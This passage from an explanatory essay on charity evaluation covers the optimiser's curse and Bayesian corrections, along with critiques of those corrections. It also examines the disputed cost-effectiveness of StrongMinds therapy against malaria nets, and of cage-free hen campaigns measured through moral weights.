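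titotal then made 15 of the charities "speculative". They were no better or worse on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity now came top 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and took the best-looking of the others would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to multiply each estimate by a factor that depends on how noisy it is. With an average true effect of 0, it is the same correction as Karnofsky's in the deworming case:

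factor = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

The correction multiplies each ordinary charity's estimate by 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 and each speculative charity's by 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, titotal's evaluator picked the better kind of charity about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

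The factor depends on the ratio of the noise in the estimates to the variation in true effects, so the curse does not always require a larger discount for more uncertain causes. If estimates in one field are twice as noisy as in another, and the true effects also vary twice as much, both fields get the same factor. A supporter of speculative work can therefore accept the mathematics and still argue that the best speculative projects really are far better than the rest.

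The correction also assumes that the evaluator knows which estimates are noisy. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 50 for half of titotal's charities and 500 for the other half, and nobody can tell which are which. An estimate of 200 lives then implies a true effect of about 84, and an estimate of 300 implies about 41. An estimate of 400 implies only about 18, because nearly all estimates that high come from the unreliable half. The top-ranked charity is therefore a worse choice than one further down the list.

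The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a general result of this kind in 2012. *A normative theory of luck* summarises their model as showing that the most successful people tend to be those whose early luck snowballed, so exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, similarly finds that where performance is simply skill plus noise, the average skill of the survivors may rise and then fall as selection becomes harsher.

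### Christian Smith's objection to the remedy

Luke Muehlhauser, then an AI risk researcher, wrote in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that the solution to the curse was "rather straightforward". Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published on the website Coverage Critic in 2019. He had been an analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, most of that time as the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness models.

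A "wrong-way reduction", a term Smith takes from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple-looking solution that turns out to be harder still. Typically, the solution would handle every case with one method *if* we had something we usually lack. Smith gives an example from his evangelical childhood, when some of his teachers answered the question of how to live with "follow the Bible". That settles whether to worship other gods, but it does not help someone decide whether to start a business.

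The Bayesian remedy requires knowing how much true effects vary between charities and how much the errors in the estimates vary. An organisation can work out both if it has compared many of its own forecasts with measured results. Charity evaluators rarely can, because nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most programmes, and many of the causes that interest effective altruists are new.

Smith thinks the usual substitutes are poor. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known. This works when a friend is in a coffee shop one block away in an unknown direction, but it works badly when someone who wants to give a vitamin at three times the trial dose assumes a 50% chance that the benefit grows faster than the dose. Asking a vitamin expert would be better.

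Another substitute is intuition, which Karnofsky preferred to an explicit formula. Smith objects that anyone who really had a prior in mind could draw it and do the calculation. In his view, Karnofsky was recommending ordinary good judgement, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound like a proven method. When Smith tries to guess the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. Any calculation that uses such a "hazy" probability could easily be out by a factor of ten in either direction.

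titotal lists further obstacles. Similar charities share sources of error, which weakens the curse, so a correction that ignores this will overshoot. An evaluator who has already re-examined the leading charities has also removed some of the luck, and nobody knows how much.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise correction, but weaker reasons to make none. Taking an estimate at face value also assumes that its errors have no spread, which is the least plausible assumption of all. Giving up numbers doesn't help either, because, as titotal notes, a ranking by gut feeling is also subject to the curse and may have larger errors. Smith offers no formula, but he suggests testing models on programmes whose results are quick to measure, learning more about the subject, and favouring options that look good under several different models. He gives bed nets as an example. Trials show that they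 prevent deaths, malaria tends to decline in places that receive them, and separate evidence shows that the insecticide kills mosquitoes and that nets reduce bites.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky had already defended using several models in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of one long chain, multiplying the guesses and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several angles, seeing which option looks best from each, and weighting each angle by its reliability.

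His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker can be very cautious about the second:

| Reason for the discount | Vaccination | Space colonisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence or speculative calculation | 50% | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation | 50% | 75% |
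| Expert opinion favours vaccination | none | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccinator have a better record | none | 95% |
| Share of the estimate that remains | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8,000 |

Space colonisation still ranks above vaccination if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by counting the people who might live on other planets. A cluster thinker would count expert opinion, the quality of the organisation, the record of similar charities and the solid calculation as points for vaccination, and the speculative calculation as one weak point for space colonisation.

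Cluster thinking limits how much weight an uncertain argument can get, however large its claim. Karnofsky would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. The averaging rule for model uncertainty has no such limit, so a 1% credence in the 100,000-fold claim makes animal welfare at least 1,000 times as promising in expectation.

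Karnofsky's main argument for the limit is that a single bad guess can ruin a chain of estimates. The economist Robin Hanson justified paying to have his body frozen after death with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying these gives a chance of success between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the propositions should have been given a probability of 1 in 100,000, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also compares the sequence thinker to a drunk person who has reasoned their way to jumping from a height, and who should trust neither the argument nor their own adjustments to it.

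Cluster thinking also has drawbacks. Its weights are hard to state, which makes them hard for others to criticise, and it pulls people towards conventional opinion. It can give equal weight to "this charity seems better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and deeper understanding. He says he at first resisted several ideas that he now thinks extremely important, including some of the arguments about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated the work behind them. His compromise is to use sequence thinking for research and cluster thinking for most final decisions.

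Uncertainty alone probably doesn't justify the limit. GiveWell's more formal companion to the essay combines several models and gives less weight to those with wider errors. This produces a limit only if the error grows with the size of the claim, the assumption that Ord questioned in the deworming case. The limit is reasonable for a chain of guesses about space colonisation, but less so for a large claim that someone has checked carefully.

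### Mistakes in the calculations

Back-of-the-envelope calculations can also contain mechanical errors that correcting for noise won't fix. Saulius Šimčikas (2019) collected dozens of them in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, after estimating how many hens corporate campaigns help per dollar. The table shows some common ones, with invented numbers in the second and third rows.

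| Mistake | Example | Answer with the mistake | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the cost of successes | A charity buys nets at $10 each and treats each one as a life saved | $10 per life | about $3,500 per life (in 2019) |
| Using the average for the marginal | The first $5 million averts a death per $2,000, the next $5 million a death per $8,000 | $3,200 per death | $8,000 or more for the next one |
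| Using the ratio of means for the mean of ratios | Saving a life costs either $1,000 or $9,000, with equal probability | $5,000 per life | $1,800 per life |
| Discounting twice for the same doubt | An evaluator applies the 87% discount to deworming's 10.9% income gain a second time | 0.2% gain | 1.4% gain |
| Leaving out indirect effects | A model of nets in Uganda counts only the deaths of children under five | 100 | 186 |

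The $10 figure comes from an old claim by the charity Nothing But Nets that $100 would save ten lives. The public also underestimates the cost. In one survey, the median guess at what a typical charity spends to save a child's life in a poor country was $40.

The third mistake is averaging the cost per life, when a donor with a fixed budget should average the good done. Here $90,000 saves either 90 lives or 10, so 50 on average. The $5,000 figure would be right only for someone who had promised to save a fixed number of lives at any price.

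The fourth row is about overcorrecting for the optimiser's curse. titotal warns that GiveWell's discount on deworming already allows for a lucky trial result, so also applying a full correction for the curse would adjust for the same luck twice.

In the last row, GiveWell adds 15% to the value of saving young children for deaths averted at older ages, and 71% for the higher incomes that children protected from malaria may earn later. Other indirect effects could lower an estimate. Šimčikas mentions that free clothes can put local textile workers out of business, and that people whose lives a charity saves will eat animal products. The second effect matters to someone who cares about both nets and hens, though most models of nets leave it out.

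### Benefits that come all at once

In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) object to the usual way of estimating marginal cost-effectiveness. Evaluators look at what recent donations achieved and assume that the next dollar will do about as much, which they call "myopic marginalism". Côté and Steuwer accept this approach for bed nets, where a little more money protects a few more children, but not for efforts to change a social norm or an institution.

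The simplest example is a farmer with a rock in her field that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing. If she assumed a second would also achieve nothing, she would hire no one, and the rock would stay where it was.

Female genital mutilation works in a similar way. In communities where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, a family that stops alone makes it harder for its daughters to marry, though every family would be better off if they all stopped. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A charity working against such a practice could look useless for years and then succeed almost completely.

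In theory, the Shapley value solves the problem by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. The two people lifting the rock therefore get half the credit each. This prevents double counting, since both were needed to move the rock and giving each full credit would count it twice. But Côté and Steuwer point out that using the Shapley value requires far more information than anyone has in aid work. They conclude that evaluators cannot identify the best charities as precisely as they would like.

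A donor could reply that expected value can account for thresholds. Suppose a norm will collapse once total spending reaches some amount between zero and $10 million, with every amount equally likely, and that its collapse would spare a million girls. The first $1 million then has a 10% chance of being enough, so it spares 100,000 girls in expectation. But the $10 million limit is a guess, and the charity's past results are little help in locating the threshold. If the objection holds, expected value can remain the goal, but evaluators lose much of the evidence they use to estimate it.

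### How GiveWell uses its estimates

Noah Haber, one of the winners of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimiser's curse. Haber wanted GiveWell to simulate the full range of each estimate and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile, which the true value has an 80% chance of exceeding. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for a similar change, with explicit penalties for uncertain estimates.

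GiveWell replied in December 2023 that it would go on ranking programmes by its best guess. It already discounts the evidence that goes into its models, so ranking by the 20th percentile as well would penalise uncertain programmes twice. Besides the discount for deworming, it keeps only 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A, but it barely discounts the results for seasonal malaria medicine because those trials are good and agree with each other. GiveWell also finds it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a programme could be "15 times as good as cash".

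GiveWell found places where it had trusted noisy data. Its model of rotavirus vaccination assumed that the virus causes 36% of children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Nigerian state of Bauchi and only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar. But a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe stomach infections by 54%. GiveWell concluded that splitting data by age, region and disease makes it especially easy to choose programmes because of noise.

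titotal is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence, because it seems to treat each programme in isolation and ignore the selection among them. In principle that is no objection. If every adjusted figure really is the average outcome to expect given the evidence, choosing the highest one adds no bias. The curse returns wherever the discounts are too small, and GiveWell concedes that it cannot check this directly because it never observes the true effects.

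The estimates remain the most important factor in GiveWell's decisions, alongside expert opinion and the grantee's record. Staff also ask whether the case for a programme makes sense when explained in words. If a model rates one programme at 20 times the value of cash and another at 10, and staff do not believe the difference, they recheck the inputs instead of lowering the 20 to 15. GiveWell cites Karnofsky's essay to support this approach, but says it has not worked out how to apply the outside considerations consistently. It hopes that follow-up data and reviews of past grants, such as the one it later published on deworming in India, will show whether its discounts are about right.

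## Malaria nets or talking therapy: one set of trials, two verdicts

StrongMinds is a charity that treats depression with group talking therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. In the version that evaluators studied in 2022, five to ten women met a trained community worker for 90 minutes once or twice a week, for four to eight weeks. The Happier Lives Institute estimated in 2022 that StrongMinds did about nine times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. In March 2023 GiveWell started from the same effect on depression but estimated that StrongMinds did 2.3 times as much good as cash transfers, with a range from 0.4 to 7.5.

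The Institute's figure implied that a dollar given to StrongMinds would do about as much good as the next dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets, while GiveWell's figure implied that it would do about a quarter as much.

Both organisations measured benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs). One WELLBY is a one-point gain on a 0 to 10 scale, usually of self-reported life satisfaction, for one person for one year. Their estimates for GiveDirectly, the charity that hands out the cash, agree at about 8 WELLBYs per $1,000, largely because GiveWell relied on the Institute's review of cash trials. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from their estimates for therapy, which are 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 from the Institute and 17 from GiveWell.

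### Where the gap comes from

The last column shows how each of GiveWell's choices changed the estimate. Multiplying its entries together gives 0.22, which turns 77 into 17.

| Step | Institute (2022) | GiveWell (2023) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial drop in depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| Discount for answers meant to please researchers | none | 20% | × 0.80 |
| Extra discount for publication bias | none | 15% | × 0.85 |
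| Discount for weaker results at scale | none | 25% | × 0.75 |
| Duration, in years at full initial strength | 2.1 | 1.7 | × 0.81 |
| Multiplier for the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 | × 0.46 |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 | × 0.72 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 | × 1.62 |

The household multiplier matters most. The Institute assumed that each woman lives with nearly five other people, who each gain 53% as much as she does, so the total benefit of treating her is 1 + 4.85 × 0.53 = 3.6 times her own. The 53% came from three studies. Two treated people caring for children with a serious neurological or psychiatric illness, and the third treated children traumatised by car accidents. GiveWell thought a very sick child would gain more from a caregiver's recovery than an ordinary relative would. A blogger noticed that the parents' depression scores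 had worsened in the car-accident study, and the Institute cut the 53% to 38%. GiveWell found studies of how family members' moods move together that implied anything from 5% to 60%, and guessed 15%.

The Institute estimated that some benefit lasts up to five years. GiveWell knew of no study in a low-income country that had followed patients of this kind of group therapy for more than 15 months, and it doubted that a four-to-eight-week course would work for so long. A critic had already complained, in *StrongMinds should not be a top-rated charity (yet)*, that StrongMinds promised in 2017 to keep following up its patients but published follow-up data for only its first two phases.

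Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In the Institute's own plot of the trials, smaller studies found larger effects, a typical sign of this bias. The Institute had discounted therapy by about 10% relative to cash, and GiveWell took off another 15%. GiveWell also expected weaker results at scale, partly because one trial found no effect after a rapid expansion of the programme it tested.

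Therapy trials also rely on participants' reports of their own mood, and some may report feeling better because they think the researchers hope they do. The Institute pointed to experiments in which interviewers' hints about the answer they expected made little difference to what participants said. GiveWell replied that such a hint would hardly undo a belief formed over weeks of therapy.

Most of the trials measured depression, not life satisfaction. The Institute assumed that an improvement of one standard deviation in depression means an improvement of one standard deviation in life satisfaction. GiveWell cut the resulting estimate by 10%, since a person without symptoms of depression isn't necessarily satisfied with life. It cut a further 20% because people selected for being depressed probably have similar, low scores, so one standard deviation among them is fewer points than in the general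 population.

In its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the Happier Lives Institute compared GiveWell's estimate of 1.8 WELLBYs per treatment with its own corrected figure of 10.5, a reduction of 83%. The Institute thought the evidence clearly supported 5% of that reduction. It considered another 45% plausible but of uncertain size, mainly the adjustments for conversion to life satisfaction and loss of effect at scale. It disagreed with the 35% that came from household benefits, and thought the evidence did not support the 15% that came from duration. It also objected that the reduction came from seven adjustments chosen by researchers and not from new data. GiveWell had itself called several of these adjustments subjective or speculative.

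GiveWell also had an informal prior about effects of this size. The Institute's figures implied that treating 19 people did as much good as preventing the death of a child under five, that one course of therapy was worth about 80% of an extra year of life, and that therapy was worth more to a recipient than $1,000 in cash. GiveWell found these comparisons hard to believe and became more sceptical because of them, although the table has no separate row for this. It acknowledged that people may not know what would make them best off. The Institute's prior came from trials of therapy in general, which suggest that large effects are normal. Both organisations were moving a noisy estimate towards a prior, as in the deworming case, but their priors were very different.

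### The Institute's revisions

The Happier Lives Institute has revised its estimate several times since, and its *Appendix to the wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) lists the versions. The fifth column below multiplies the WELLBYs per $1,000 by the cost.

| Version | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Multiple of cash | Cost per person | WELLBYs per person | Gain for each relative | Discount for publication bias |
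|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26 | 12 | $170 | 4.4 | not counted | 11% |
| 2022, corrected | 62 | 8 | $170 | 10.5 | 38% | 11% |
| November 2023 | 30 | 4 | $63 | 1.9 | 16% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 47 | 6 | $43 | 2.0 | 16% | 29% |
| November 2024 | 40 | 5.3 | $45 | 1.8 | 16% | 31% |

The Happier Lives Institute's first multiple, which had a 95% interval of 4 to 24, was high because the Institute then estimated that cash produced only 2 WELLBYs per $1,000. Before the 2023 revision, the Institute expected its estimate to fall by about 25% or more, and it fell by half.

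The estimated benefit per person, in the fifth column, fell by more than four fifths between 2022 and 2023. The headline figure fell by only half because StrongMinds had become much cheaper. By November 2024, the Institute put the benefit at 1.80 WELLBYs per person, the same as GiveWell's best guess of 1.8 the year before. The Institute had lowered its figure for household benefits to 16%, against GiveWell's 15%, and its discount for publication bias was now larger than GiveWell's. The match is partly luck, since the Institute still considers answers given to please a minor problem and uses a higher conversion to life satisfaction. But the "subjective" adjustments of 2023 predicted the Institute's later result very well. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which looks for promising causes, concluded that the controversy had exposed weaknesses in the research on therapy and shown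 how much its results depend on the method of correcting for bias.

The 2024 estimate also had to take account of an awkward new trial. Baird and colleagues had tested a version of the StrongMinds programme in Uganda and found only a very small effect. The Happier Lives Institute's *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) reports that this trial alone would imply 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, just below the Institute's updated figure of 7.55 for cash. The Institute gave the trial a weight of 20%. It gave 64% to a review of 84 trials of psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries, and 16% to before-and-after data from StrongMinds. For the total to come out at 40.4, those two sources must average about 48.7:

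0.2 × 6.95 + 0.8 × 48.7 = 40.4

The Institute gave the trial a low weight partly because StrongMinds was working through a partner organisation and treating adolescents for the first time, with young and inexperienced facilitators. Also, about 44% of participants attended no sessions, and the later surveys overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, it was the only randomised trial of anything like the charity's own programme. Giving it half the weight produces an estimate of about 28 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 3.7 times the figure for cash. The estimate drops below cash only if the trial gets almost all the weight.

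Some of these objections to the trial have weakened since, because StrongMinds now works entirely through partners. Former patients, government health workers, teachers and other charities deliver the therapy instead of the charity's own staff (Happier Lives Institute, 2025). This has made the programme far cheaper. StrongMinds spent $9.8 million on 426,642 people in 2024, or $23 each, and its *2026 Q2 Report* (2026) puts the cost per person for the year so far at $10.55. The Institute has kept its estimate at 40, based on the 2023 cost, but calculated that a cost of $20 would raise it to 90.

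At $10.55 per person, the same arithmetic gives about 170 WELLBYs per $1,000, more than 20 times as many as cash transfers. This assumes that each person still gains 1.8 WELLBYs, although the course has been cut from 12 weeks to six and StrongMinds is studying a single session. A published study by StrongMinds found no significant loss from cutting sessions, but one such result is weak evidence that there is no loss. The charity is raising money for a new randomised trial with the research organisation IDinsight.

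### GiveWell's weights for death, illness and income

Therapy and cash both improve the lives of people who would be alive anyway, so comparing them needs no view about how bad death is. Comparing therapy with nets does. GiveWell normally makes such comparisons with its own moral weights. These are the values that GiveWell published in 2025:

| Outcome | Units |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
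| Preventing a year of life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Averting the death of a child aged five to nine | 134 |
| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 can double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. With the weights in the table, these outcomes are worth 15, 240 and about 254 units. The cash figure leaves out indirect benefits. Someone who valued income ten times as highly would still prefer the malaria programme, though by less than a factor of two.

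After its survey in Ghana and Kenya, GiveWell adopted a weight of 100 units per death as a compromise. IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people for it in 2018 and 2019. Some questions were about the money value of small changes in the risk of death, and others were about choosing between a programme that saves lives and one that gives cash to many families. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences* puts the value of averting the death of a child under five at $65,906, 4.9 times the median among GiveWell's staff. Many respondents argued that a child could still achieve a great deal, or that no amount of money justifies giving up the chance to save a life.

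In GiveWell's units, the survey implied a ratio of 230 to 1 and the staff's answers a ratio of 47 to 1. GiveWell settled on 100 to 1. Donors in the later survey weren't asked to compare deaths with income, so the basic ratio still depends on this compromise.

Many respondents would never switch to the cash programme, however many families it helped. Their answers imply an infinite value for a life, which an average cannot include, so the result depends on how the analyst treats them. In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to try again in Kenya and India with better checks on understanding, more time to think and rewards for careful answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were similar to those of 2019, and about a quarter of respondents again said that no number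 of extra cash recipients would change their minds. They may hold that view or may be refusing to answer the question. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* recommends keeping the 2019 method.

### Putting a death on the life-satisfaction scale

The Institute prefers to rely on people's reports about their own lives rather than their judgements about trade-offs. GiveWell sees advantages in this, because life satisfaction is a relevant outcome and the estimates can change with new data. But nobody can report their life satisfaction after death, so a WELLBY figure for nets needs two further assumptions. One is about what makes death bad, and the other is about the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

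GiveWell sets out the calculation from the Institute's 2022 study of malaria nets:

1. Average life satisfaction is 4.95 out of 10.
2. With a neutral point of 0.5, each further year of life is worth 4.45 WELLBYs.
3. Someone saved from malaria would on average have died at 20 and now lives to 70, gaining 50 years, or 222.5 WELLBYs.
4. At $3,000 per death averted, that is about 74 WELLBYs per $1,000.
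5. Sparing families grief adds 2.4, and higher incomes add 4, for a total of about 81.

This calculation follows deprivationism, the view that death is bad because it deprives the person of the good life they would have had, so the younger the victim, the worse the death. The time-relative interest account also counts the lost years but discounts them when the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self. A baby has few plans or memories, so its death counts for less than an older child's. The Institute considered versions in which a life reaches its full value at 5 or at 25. Epicureanism holds that death is not bad for the person who dies. On that view, the only benefit of nets is preventing grief and lost income, which comes to 6.4 WELLBYs per $1,000.

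Each view faces an objection. Deprivationism makes the death of a newborn worse than that of a five-year-old, contrary to GiveWell's own weights. Epicureanism implies that a painless death does the victim no harm. The time-relative account seems to permit a pregnant woman to take a drug that relieves her illness but causes serious birth defects, because a fetus has almost no connection to the person who will live with them.

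The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) estimates that averting the death of a child under five is worth either 154 times (on deprivationism) or 33 times (on the time-relative account) as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year. GiveWell's weights for young children lie between these figures, though GiveWell did not derive them from either theory.

The evidence on the neutral point is thin. A question put to 70 people in Ghana and Kenya as part of IDinsight's survey gave 0.56, close to the 0.5 that GiveWell uses. A UK survey of 75 people gave about 2. One critic of the Institute's study argued that no value above 2 is defensible, and the Institute replied that it was reluctant to call other people's intuitions unreasonable.

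The next table applies the 2022 study's inputs to several neutral points. For illustration, the third column assumes that the time-relative account halves the value of the life-years saved. The discount would be more than half for infants and less than half for adults.

| Neutral point | Nets, deprivationism | Nets, time-relative (half value) | Nets, Epicureanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 48 | 6 |
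| 0.5 | 81 | 43 | 6 |
| 2 | 56 | 31 | 6 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 6 |

All figures are in WELLBYs per $1,000. At a neutral point of 5, the average life in the calculation would count as slightly worse than no life, so saving it would be a small loss.

### How much of the disagreement is about facts

The gap between nine times cash and 2.3 times cash is almost entirely empirical. Better trials could show how long the benefits last, whether relatives gain and how far life satisfaction rises when depression lifts. The comparison with cash also depends on a question of value. If a woman would rather have $1,000 than a course of therapy, but would report greater satisfaction after the therapy, an evaluator has to decide whether to go by her preference or her reported satisfaction. The Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities* favours reported satisfaction, because people may lack information about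 therapy or be put off by stigma. It adds that it compares therapy for depressed people with cash for poor people in general.

The ranking against nets depends on both kinds of disagreement. Here are the neutral points above which therapy does more good than nets, using the same inputs for nets as before:

| Estimate for therapy | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Therapy wins above (deprivationism) | Therapy wins above (time-relative, half value) |
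|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, 2023 | 17 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Institute, November 2024 | 40 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Institute, 2022, corrected | 62 | 1.6 | any neutral point from 0 |

The Institute complained that GiveWell had chosen the philosophical assumptions most favourable to saving lives and had not pointed out that other reasonable ones reverse the ranking. The complaint is only partly fair if GiveWell's estimate of 17 for therapy is right, because a donor would then need an Epicurean view, or a neutral point close to the average life satisfaction of the people saved, to prefer therapy. GiveWell also redid the comparison with its usual weights instead of WELLBYs, and StrongMinds came out about 20% as cost-effective as nets, much the same as before. The complaint is much stronger if the estimate is 40, since a donor who leans towards the time-relative account could then prefer therapy with a neutral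 point as low as 1. Because the effect of the moral assumptions depends on the factual estimate, the dispute can't be divided into fixed factual and moral shares.

The Happier Lives Institute takes no position on the philosophical questions. In 2023 it kept recommending StrongMinds and added the Against Malaria Foundation as a second top charity. Its top charities are now StrongMinds and Friendship Bench, which offers individual therapy in Zimbabwe.

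The fall in StrongMinds' costs may matter more than any of this. If a person treated for $10.55 still gains 1.8 WELLBYs, therapy produces nearly twice as much per $1,000 as the highest figure for nets in the table, even for a deprivationist with a neutral point of 0. If the cheaper programme works only as well as the one in the Ugandan trial, which implies about 0.3 WELLBYs per person, therapy produces about 30 WELLBYs per $1,000, and whether it beats nets again depends on how bad death is. GiveWell was still citing its 2023 comparison in July 2025.

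## Hens and humans: averaging over moral weights

Comparing nets with cage-free campaigns requires a judgement about how much another animal's suffering counts, which the dispute over nets and therapy did not, because both of those help people. Cage-free campaigners win pledges from food companies and then press the companies to keep them. To compare the result with saving a child from malaria, an evaluator has to estimate how many hens a dollar helps, how much pain each hen escapes, how likely hens are to feel anything, and how intensely they would feel it.

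### Hens per dollar

The Humane League runs cage-free campaigns in the United States and Britain and supports more than 80 allied groups worldwide. Its *Cost effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* estimates that the campaigns moved about two hens out of cages per dollar from 2015 to 2024. The charity's staff started with the number of hens covered by company promises, kept only the share that companies had moved out of cages, reduced the total to leave credit for other groups, and divided by the cost.

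Animal Charity Evaluators recommends charities to donors who want to help animals. Its report *The Humane League* (2025) estimates 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44, for the part of the League's work that holds companies to existing promises.

Much of the gap comes from whether an estimate counts the years by which a campaign speeds up a company's switch to cage-free housing. A hen spends little more than a year in a laying house, so bringing the switch forward by ten years spares about eight flocks. Animal Charity Evaluators counts those years, but its figures for them are "very rough estimates", and it gave the whole calculation only moderate weight. The Humane League leaves them out because it believes that hens would almost never leave their cages without campaigns, so there is no later date to count from. That belief supports a higher figure, because a switch that would never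 otherwise have happened spares every future flock. The Humane League says that anyone with a view about the years can multiply its figure by them.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, needed one number for a fund that divides donations between nets, animals and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities explained how it blended the two estimates when a reader asked:

| Step | Hens per dollar |
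|---|---|
| The charity's own figure | 2 |
| Multiplied by 6 to 15, for change that comes sooner | 12 to 30 |
| Reduced by 70%, because the next dollar probably does less than past ones | 3.6 to 9 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators' figure, as a distribution with a mean of 14 | 2 to 44 |
| Equal-weight blend of the last two rows | 10 (3.6 to 29) |

The multiplier is an assumption and the 70% is, in the organisation's words, "a rough guess". The reader pointed out that the 11 is also an average over past spending and should get some discount too. Cutting it by a third would lower the blend from 10 to about 8. Rethink Priorities conceded that the two estimates may not be independent, which would make its range too narrow, but said other factors matter more to the fund's decisions.

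Earlier estimates were much higher. In 2018, Open Philanthropy was using a figure of over 200 hens per dollar. Šimčikas's 2019 study for Rethink Priorities, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent*, covered all the campaigns for chickens from 2005 to 2018. It found $57 million of spending on hens and promises covering 310 million hens at a time. With a 64% chance that companies follow through and 15 years of effect, that comes to about 42 hens per dollar. Some of the decline since then is probably real, because the most willing companies moved first and most companies with a 2025 deadline are not reporting progress.

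### From a hen to a human life-year

titotal, the blogger who simulated the optimiser's curse, followed the rest of the calculation in *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*. It relies on the Welfare Footprint Project, whose researchers estimate how long farm animals spend in pain of different intensities. They found that a caged hen spends 323 hours of her laying life distressed because she has no nest, while a cage-free hen spends 16. They class this distress as disabling pain.

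Rethink Priorities' model counts a year of disabling pain as 2 to 10 DALYs, equivalent to losing 2 to 10 years of healthy life. The 307 hours of disabling pain a hen is spared are 3.5% of a year, so they are worth 0.07 to 0.35 DALYs before any adjustment for species. Adding the other pains and taking middle values gives 0.24 DALYs per hen. About 80% of that comes from disabling pain, so the result depends heavily on which value between 2 and 10 is used.

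The last step multiplies by 0.332, Rethink Priorities' moral weight for a chicken, which already includes the chance that chickens feel nothing. With 10 hens per dollar, $1,000 does this much:

| Step | Figure | Total per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens helped per dollar | 10 | 10,000 hens |
| Pain averted per hen, in unweighted DALYs | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| Chance of sentience and intensity of feeling | 0.332 | about 800 DALYs |
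| Nets, for comparison | | about 20 DALYs |

On these figures, the campaign does about 40 times as much good as nets. titotal started from 25 hens per dollar and got about 100 times. Three other published comparisons used nearly the same sources and got 1,500, 60 and 35 times. titotal traced the 1,500 to pain weights about ten times as high, with no discount for future campaigns. The 60 came partly from a mismatch between two figures for how long a hen lays eggs. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities replied that using the longer lifespan for caged hens was a cautious choice, though he could not say whether it was deliberate.

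The hen campaign and nets do equal good at a moral weight of 20 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.008. The campaign does more good if a hen's pain counts for more than about a 120th of the same pain in a human. This threshold rises to 0.023 at 3.6 hens per dollar and falls to 0.003 at 29.

A donor might also think that nets are the wrong comparison, because persuading companies is advocacy, and its effects are harder to verify than those of a net. In the discussion of *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author compared hen campaigns with advocacy for global health, such as persuading people to give more to good charities. The author thinks such advocacy does about ten times as much good as giving to those charities directly. After this and one other correction, the author estimated that hen campaigns do about 3.3 times as much good as the global health advocacy,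 still assuming that only pleasure and pain matter.

### Where the 0.332 comes from

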